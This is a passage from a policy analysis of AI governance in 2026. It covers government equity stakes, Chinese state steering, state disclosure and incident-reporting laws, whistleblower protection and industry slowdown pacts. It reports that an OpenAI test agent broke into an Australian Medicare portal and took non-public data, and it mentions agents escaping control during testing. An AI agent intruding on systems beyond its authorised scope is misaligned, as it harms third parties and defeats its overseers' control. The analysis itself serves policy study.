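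The bill would also restrict using the Act to buy shares. The Pentagon used the Act this way in July 2025, when it agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a mining company, under a section that does not mention shares. The bill would keep the government's stake below 15% and allow a purchase only if the company could not raise private money on reasonable terms. The government therefore could not buy shares in a developer that could raise private money as easily as Anthropic did when it listed its shares. A proposed amendment in the House Rules Committee (2026) collection would have gone further by stopping the government from buying any shares with the Act's main investment funds.

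### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation means growing government control over a company that remains privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that it is already under way in the United States and will probably go through stages. At first the government seeks to monitor companies through tests and reports. It then requires its approval for some releases. Later it integrates developers into military and intelligence work, with secure facilities and first claim on computing power. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

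The essay predicts that this process will speed up because of a model with alarming abilities, a training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence or a Chinese breakthrough. Events in 2026 fit parts of the theory. Mythos Preview led to a review process for new models, and officials improvised an export order when they thought Fable 5 was dangerous.

But the government has also lost or given up control. Commerce withdrew its order after 18 days, a court struck down much of the campaign against Anthropic, and the June executive order expressly avoided a licensing system. The theory of soft nationalisation is also hard to disprove if every new rule counts as a step towards it. Food and aircraft manufacturers face much stricter inspection than AI developers, yet nobody thinks the state has taken them over. A better sign of soft nationalisation would be the government gaining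 the right to make a company's ordinary business decisions, such as which customers it serves or what research it does.

### A single national project

Some people want the state to run frontier AI development itself. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would bring the leading developers into one project like the Manhattan Project. He thought private companies could not protect such powerful systems from foreign spies or be trusted to command them.

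The strongest argument for a single project is security, because national security agencies could guard one isolated site more closely than five commercial ones. A single project could also delay a dangerous model without falling behind an American rival. It could pool scarce computing power, and elected leaders would answer for its decisions.

These advantages depend on the project being well run. One site would be easier to guard, but a spy who got in could steal everything. A slower domestic race might be safer, but China might respond to a military AI project by speeding up its own. Elected leaders would be formally responsible for the project, though voters and most legislators would know little about it because it would be classified. In a 2024 paper for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against a single Western project, mainly because they thought it would concentrate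 too much power.

The president could not create such a project simply by seizing companies. In 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.8 trillion by the valuations Deutscher used in July 2026. The government would also have to pay for Google DeepMind and find a way to separate it from Google's search and cloud businesses. It could start more cheaply by hiring a company to run a government-owned laboratory, as it does at Los Alamos, but the new laboratory would have to catch up with the private ones.

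### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns part of an AI company profits when it regulates the company lightly. If it held OpenAI's proposed 5% stake and delaying a dangerous model lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public stake would lose about $4.3 billion in value. Axios points out that the government would then have a financial interest in its own decisions about releasing OpenAI's models.

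The government already benefits when companies succeed, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits. But corporate tax applies to every profitable company, while a stake in only one developer would give officials a reason to help it against its rivals. Lutnick has negotiated several of the government's shareholdings and signed the export order against Anthropic. If the government had owned part of OpenAI in June 2026, Anthropic's customers would have had good reason to wonder whether he signed the order to protect the country or to protect the government's investment.

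Government ownership could also weaken the public's protection against the government. A president who wants a developer to change its usage policy would have another way to press it, and a company that expects the state to rescue it will be slow to refuse. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes strict regulation, also warned against government stakes and nationalisation. For anyone worried about an AI-enabled seizure of power, control by one company's founders is already bad, and combining it with control of the army and the police would be worse.

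If the aim is to share the profits, a tax on all large AI companies would do so without giving officials a reason to favour one of them. A public fund could also reduce the conflict of interest by holding the same percentage of every developer, giving up its votes and barring its managers from discussing policy with regulators. The fund would still earn more if the whole industry grew quickly, which could make the government reluctant to slow all the companies down.

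### How China steers its AI companies

China's government has more ways to influence companies than the US government does, so it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials use approvals, public contracts, access to computing and private instructions to guide companies that remain commercial.

The Communist Party is present inside most large Chinese companies. Its constitution requires a party organisation wherever there are at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support that organisation's activities. ByteDance has had a party committee since 2017. In 2018, after regulators shut one of the company's apps, its founder Zhang Yiming apologised publicly and promised to strengthen party work and hire thousands more content reviewers. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. Private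 companies seldom give their committees that formal right, so the presence of a committee does not by itself show that it decides which models the company trains.

Golden shares give Chinese officials a clearer role inside companies. In 2021 an investor backed by the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance said the stake did not affect its business outside China. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund linked to the regulator had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both stakes were in businesses that publish news or video, which suggests that the state mainly wanted to control content. There is no public record of a director appointed through either stake deciding whether to release a frontier model.

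The Chinese state has a more direct say when a company launches an AI service. Since 2022 companies have had to register algorithms that could influence public opinion, and since 2023 most public chatbots have needed a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Under an official technical standard issued in 2024, developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research or offers only abroad, so they leave much the same gap for internal deployment as the American review does.

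Officials also influence companies by investing in them and by pressing them to use Chinese chips. Funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025, and the national government has set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion). The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, to encourage them to use Chinese ones. The newspaper had earlier reported that officials urged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but the training kept failing, which delayed the model, and the company returned to Nvidia's chips for that work.

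The Chinese government also restricts where people and technology can go. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports and could not travel abroad freely. The founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, built the company in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell it to Meta for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government opened a review within days. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the government had stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the sale. Moving a company abroad may therefore not free its Chinese founders from Beijing's control, especially if they or their families still visit China.

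### Where Chinese companies keep discretion

Chinese developers still make many important decisions themselves. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, while ByteDance has kept its strongest Doubao models closed. Two companies in the same market would probably not have chosen differently if the state dictated such decisions. DeepSeek grew with money from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, without depending on a state investor. When it cut its prices sharply in 2024, Alibaba and ByteDance had to cut theirs too.

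The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reason to leave this freedom in place. If the state took over a company, its engineers could resign or work less hard, and a company that spent its time reporting to officials would fall behind. The essay expects tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal seizure, even in a crisis over Taiwan. It also warns that each country may mistake the other's oversight for a military programme and tighten its own control in response.

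These links to the state are not enough evidence that Chinese developers work for the military. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the developers are deeply involved in China's military industry. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but did not publish the evidence. Chinese military purchasing documents mention DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those models, so an army could use them without the company's help, just as Chinese researchers with military links have used Meta's Llama.

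A Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic to refuse such work. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist with national intelligence, and courts answer to the Communist Party. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. In 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Ma largely disappeared from public life, and neither company fought the government in court. Chinese executives can choose how to build a model and whom to sell it to, but they have little protection if the state objects.

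## Laws on disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblowers

Where courts are independent, a statute can restrain officials as well as companies. Chinese regulators, by contrast, stopped Ant Group's share sale without having to defend the decision before an independent judge. A statute also covers companies that would never sign a voluntary accord, and it stays in force when the president changes. Trump could revoke Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office because it was an executive order, but he cannot revoke a California law.

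The first laws on frontier AI require developers to report serious accidents, but probably did not cover the best-known accidents of 2026.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow safety practices, but lets each company choose its own. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. It argues that developers have much of the expertise, and that their disclosures will help legislators write better rules later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

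New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

One chapter of the EU AI Act deals with general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they comply with it by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

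| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market; stricter duties normally start at 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California | A summary of the training data; most safety documents go to regulators |
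| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Internal deployment | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Largely follows California | Mostly outside the Act until the model reaches the market |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks | No section of its own; general labour law applies | Protects staff, former staff and contractors |
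| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Enforcement | A watchdog alleges one violation; the state has sued OpenAI under other laws | Not yet possible | The Commission's powers began in August 2026 |

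The New York penalty figure is the maximum given in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Hochul's office had earlier announced penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days, if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Officials can fairly easily check whether a model reaches this threshold, but the threshold doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A company that learned to train more efficiently could build a dangerous model without reaching it. New York's original bill also covered some cheaper models distilled from frontier models. The final version uses California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But New York's Department of Financial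 Services has broad power to write further rules, so it may be able to close some gaps without a new law.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, but it sets no minimum standards for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that this kind of reporting duty encourages a company to assess its models less rigorously, or to skip the assessment.

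SB 53 also gives some legal force to a company's own promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. Before 2026 a watchdog could only embarrass a company over a broken promise, but California's attorney general can now ask a court to penalise the company. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise less, and a developer may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

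On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits AB 1405 covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These laws regulate the auditors, and a developer needs an audit only if another state law requires one.

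Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He had vetoed a tougher frontier AI bill in 2024. His term ends in January 2027. His successor could cancel the order, but repealing SB 53 would require the legislature.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

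Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

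The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised on 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian legislators on 6 October, where the company conceded that it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

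The table counts each deadline from 12 August, the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered the breach.

| Rule | Who would have received a report | Deadline | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | 15 August | No, it was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code | The European Commission's AI Office | 17 August, if it was a serious cyber security breach | Probably not |
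| Australian data breach law | The privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable | Probably not |

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the Medicare breach injured nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

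Arnold and Llerena conclude that, under this definition, OpenAI arguably did not have to report July's attack on Hugging Face. A state official confirmed this reading, testifying at an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Medicare breach involved far fewer agents and fits the fourth category even less well, because the agent broke through an Australian agency's defences and no one has shown that it used deception to get through OpenAI's.

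The EU Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a serious incident also requires harm such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Australian data breach law protects personal information and places the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, so an intruder has no duty to notify anyone.

Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have reported to an office in California, which had no duty to tell the Australian government. A rule requiring developers to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovering a break-in would have alerted Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. But it would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the break-in. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents during tests and to stop testing whenever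 the monitors are not working.

### Repairing the reporting rules

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on what officials can learn from an incident rather than how many people it hurts. A company would report unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, and failures of its safeguards, including in unreleased models. Current reports need little more than a date and a short description. Under their proposal, a company could send a simple notice while still dealing with the problem and a full account later, and officials could investigate if the account left out something important.

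One objection is that agencies would receive more trivial reports than they could handle, since a developer that runs billions of tests will see millions of odd results. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine minor incidents into periodic, anonymised reports, which should help. An agency would still need enough technical staff to recognise the few incidents that matter.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. By then, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and faced criticism. Companies that report voluntarily draw more scrutiny than those that stay silent, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a rule that also bound its rivals, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

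On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance to sue OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

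No court has yet tested these allegations. If Bonta wins, the old laws may turn out to be stronger than SB 53, because a judge who finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it. For example, the judge could forbid OpenAI from testing hacking agents without working monitors. But such a lawsuit can take years and binds only the defendant. If a statute set a clear rule, every developer would know in advance what it had to do.

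### Who may speak up

OpenAI's staff could have told officials about the Medicare breach before the company did. SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update their directors on the reports.

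*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this protection. The final law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most other staff. For example, SB 53 would not protect a designer of ChatGPT's menus who told the attorney general that test agents had reached the open internet. California's general labour law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but the designer might struggle to name a law that OpenAI had broken. Computer crime laws usually require intent, and SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

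The designer would be better protected in New York, even though the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The state's labour law covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no one has broken a law. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects a similarly wide group, and it has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

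Wider protection could make it easier for a spy or a disgruntled employee to pass on trade secrets. A legislature can protect everyone who works on a model, including contractors, and still reduce that risk by covering only reports to an official who has a duty of confidentiality. Those workers would then need another route, such as a legislative committee, if the official ignored them.

### Federal pre-emption

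A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can therefore override SB 53 and the RAISE Act by passing a law, but the president cannot override them by order. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 instead told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also created a Justice Department team to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding. A judge could strike down SB 53 only if it violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety.

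Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 offered federal audits and incident reports alongside a three-year block on state laws about AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the draft had taken effect on 1 January 2027, it would probably have suspended the RAISE Act on the day that act came into force.

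Supporters of a national standard argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies, and that states lack the expertise to judge threats to national security. The argument about expense is the weaker of the two, because the main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the two laws are so similar that a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. California's SB 53 also allows the state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

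Developers' positions have shifted. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to override state rules. OpenAI now supports California's auditing laws and wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and opposed the 2025 moratorium. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the auditing laws because it feared a separate Californian standard. A developer can sincerely want federal rules and still hope they will be weaker than California's, so its view of a particular bill is more informative than its support for "national standards".

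Before the November elections, Congress was unlikely to pass anything on AI beyond a weak measure on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). Democrats won both houses and will take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but considers a federal standard now possible. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that a bill must also survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding him would take up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including many Republicans.

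The elections therefore make pre-emption without federal safety rules very unlikely, but strong federal rules still need Trump's consent or a large bipartisan majority. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws remain in force, which gives supporters of stricter rules a reason to hold out for a good bargain. One reasonable compromise would make the federal rules a minimum, so a state could still require faster reports or protect more whistleblowers.

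### Stronger proposals

Disclosure laws let a company release a dangerous model as long as it describes the danger. A licensing law would require official approval first, as the law already does for new medicines. Opponents expect slow decisions that favour companies with large legal departments. Officials could also use licensing to extract private concessions, as they could with a secret review. Supporters can reply that the June export order already worked like a licence, but without a published test or a deadline. An independent agency with fixed criteria, a 60-day deadline and court appeals would leave less room for private bargains. Licensing would still give the government more power over developers than any disclosure law does, and the design of the agency would matter as much as the test it applied.

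Liability relies on courts to act after harm occurs, rather than on officials to act beforehand. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53's supporters gave up liability provisions to get the law passed. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would remove a 2% chance that a model causes $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so a company liable for all the damage would buy the safeguard. If the company expected victims to recover only a quarter of their losses, its expected cost would be $5 million, and it would save money by taking the risk.

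Victims may struggle to prove which model harmed them or what the developer did wrong, and good incident reports would help with this. Compulsory insurance would help when a disaster was large enough to bankrupt the company before it had paid its victims, but neither measure would deter an executive who thought the danger was imaginary.

Legislators could also place duties on the board. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar law could require directors to read the safety evidence for each major model, including those used only inside the company, and to record why they let it proceed. SB 53 makes companies describe their internal governance but does not require the board to decide anything in particular.

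Critics fear that directors would sign whatever their lawyers drafted, or that capable people would refuse to serve. The duty would be most useful at companies with a controlling founder. A SpaceX director cannot remove Musk, but one who faced personal penalties would have a strong reason to ask questions and write down the answers.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI that greatly surpasses human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) in Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

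Supporters of a ban argue that some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. If a company loses control of a system that can outwit everyone trying to stop it, fines and incident reports are useless. Supporters also think the public, rather than a few executives, should make a decision with such consequences.

Reason's main objection is that the list of precursors would catch models already in use. This drafting problem is serious because a narrower list might let a developer come very close to the forbidden system. Another objection is that China would continue. Supporters can answer that a race is also dangerous for the winner if nobody can control the result, and that the United States could hardly ask China to stop while American companies went ahead. Still, an American ban would do little about foreign developers without an agreement that each side could verify.

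Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress. The ban would not affect most current products. But developers already use models in much of their research, so legislators would have to set a threshold for how much AI help is allowed. Anthropic has already had to rewrite its own definition of that threshold.

### The Manchester Compact

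An international agreement could address both foreign competition and incidents that cross borders. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

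The G20 includes the United States and China, which have the leading developers, and Australia, which has already suffered a breach. It works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Britain may therefore ask other governments to accept commitments that are not yet in British law.

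Governments would find it easiest to agree on a narrow commitment to notify each other of incidents. They adopted a treaty on early notification five months after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet Union did not announce for more than two days. The treaty requires a state to warn other states that might be affected by an accident. A comparable rule for AI would require the US government to tell the Australian government as soon as it learned that an American company's model had broken into an Australian system. In the Medicare case, the US government would first have had to hear of the breach from OpenAI, and no American law clearly required OpenAI to report it.

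## Competition, penalties and government capacity

Even if American law had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, a $1 million fine would have given it little reason to do so. Companies obey a rule more reliably when they expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it.

### What a penalty has to exceed

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

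*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If skipping a safety test would earn a company $50 million and regulators would punish one such violation in 20, the fine has to be more than $1 billion to deter the company.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York has the same limit for a first violation. The European Union's maximum for a large developer is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic told investors in October that its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Its amended prospectus put the figure at $16.96 billion (Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*).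 A $1 million fine is about 0.006% of either figure, or about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes that quarter.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. But a European fine imposed in 2026 would depend on revenue in 2025, when the company was much smaller. Anadolu Ajansı reports revenue of $2.55 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The table uses that figure plus an assumed $2.5 billion for the fourth quarter, and shows how likely punishment would have to be to deter a violation worth $50 million.

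| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, or New York for a first violation | $1 million | Certain punishment would not be enough |
| EU, based on 2025 revenue | About $150 million | 33% |
| EU, at the revenue rate of late 2026 | About $2 billion | 2.5% |

A California court could count several violations separately, but it would need more than 50 to cancel out a gain of $50 million. Regulators also seldom impose the maximum. In 2023 they fined Meta €1.2 billion under the EU's data protection law, a record at the time but only about 1% of Meta's turnover, when the law allowed up to 4%.

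The gain can also be far larger than $50 million. If a company believed that skipping a safeguard would make it the first to automate AI research, it might value that lead at tens of billions of dollars, and none of the fines in the table would deter it.

Becker's formula treats the company as a single person, but the people who break a rule rarely pay the fine. A manager may collect a bonus for an early launch years before shareholders pay the fine for it. Personal liability removes that advantage because managers can be punished themselves. Anyone who wilfully defied the June export order risked prison, which helps to explain why Anthropic switched off two models overnight.

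Losing the right to sell a model can also cost more than a fine. If one model earned a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and its users did not switch to another Claude model, each day off the market would cost the company about $37 million in revenue.

Reputational damage is harder to measure in money. When news leaked in 2019 that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case, its share price rose, so investors at least did not think the scandal had damaged the business. An AI company may worry more about losing staff. Amodei writes that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and he is promoting his own company. Recruits also cannot reward practices they cannot see, such as careful monitoring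 of internal tests.

### Why one company's delay achieves little

Competition may also push a company to move faster than it thinks wise, even if it breaks no rules. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter about automated AI research, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The letter eventually gathered 1,386 signatures.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, made the estimate using a computer simulation in which AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI. The forecasters compared arrival dates with and without the delay across a wide range of assumptions.

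The simulated delay is so small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can improve their methods and keep training existing models, so the next pretraining run starts late but should go better. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. The group also wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), so it has a reason to find small measures inadequate.

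But the group predicts a larger effect from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If the company kept doing this throughout the period of fastest progress, the group estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's simulation and finds that research slows only a little because staff keep working with the best model already in use. The two analyses broadly agree,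 but any mistake in the simulation would affect both.

Competitors would limit the benefit even if a company stopped all its research. Suppose Anthropic were two months ahead of its nearest rival and stopped for six months. The rival would reach the dangerous capability first, only two months later than Anthropic would have. However long the leader stops, it can delay the capability by no more than its lead over the next company.

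*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers slowed down together, they might therefore have up to a year before Chinese ones caught up, or somewhat more if Chinese developers progress partly by imitating American models. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he wants the US to pause immediately and then try to negotiate a pause with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first.

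A pause by one company could still be worthwhile if it persuaded others to follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody joins it. This plan limits what the company loses if the others don't follow, and the company can define the pause to suit its own teams instead of negotiating a definition with competitors. It would still have to judge whether its rivals had paused, and they would have a reason to exaggerate how much they had stopped.

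Anthropic could afford such an experiment for a while. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that customers have alternatives. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing power during a pause.

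### Whether companies may agree to slow down

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose customers to the others. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly may well be one.

Developers came close to such an agreement in September. On the 12th, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working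 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued the four companies in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want a court order stopping the alleged agreement and three times their losses in damages. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged victims are paying subscribers.

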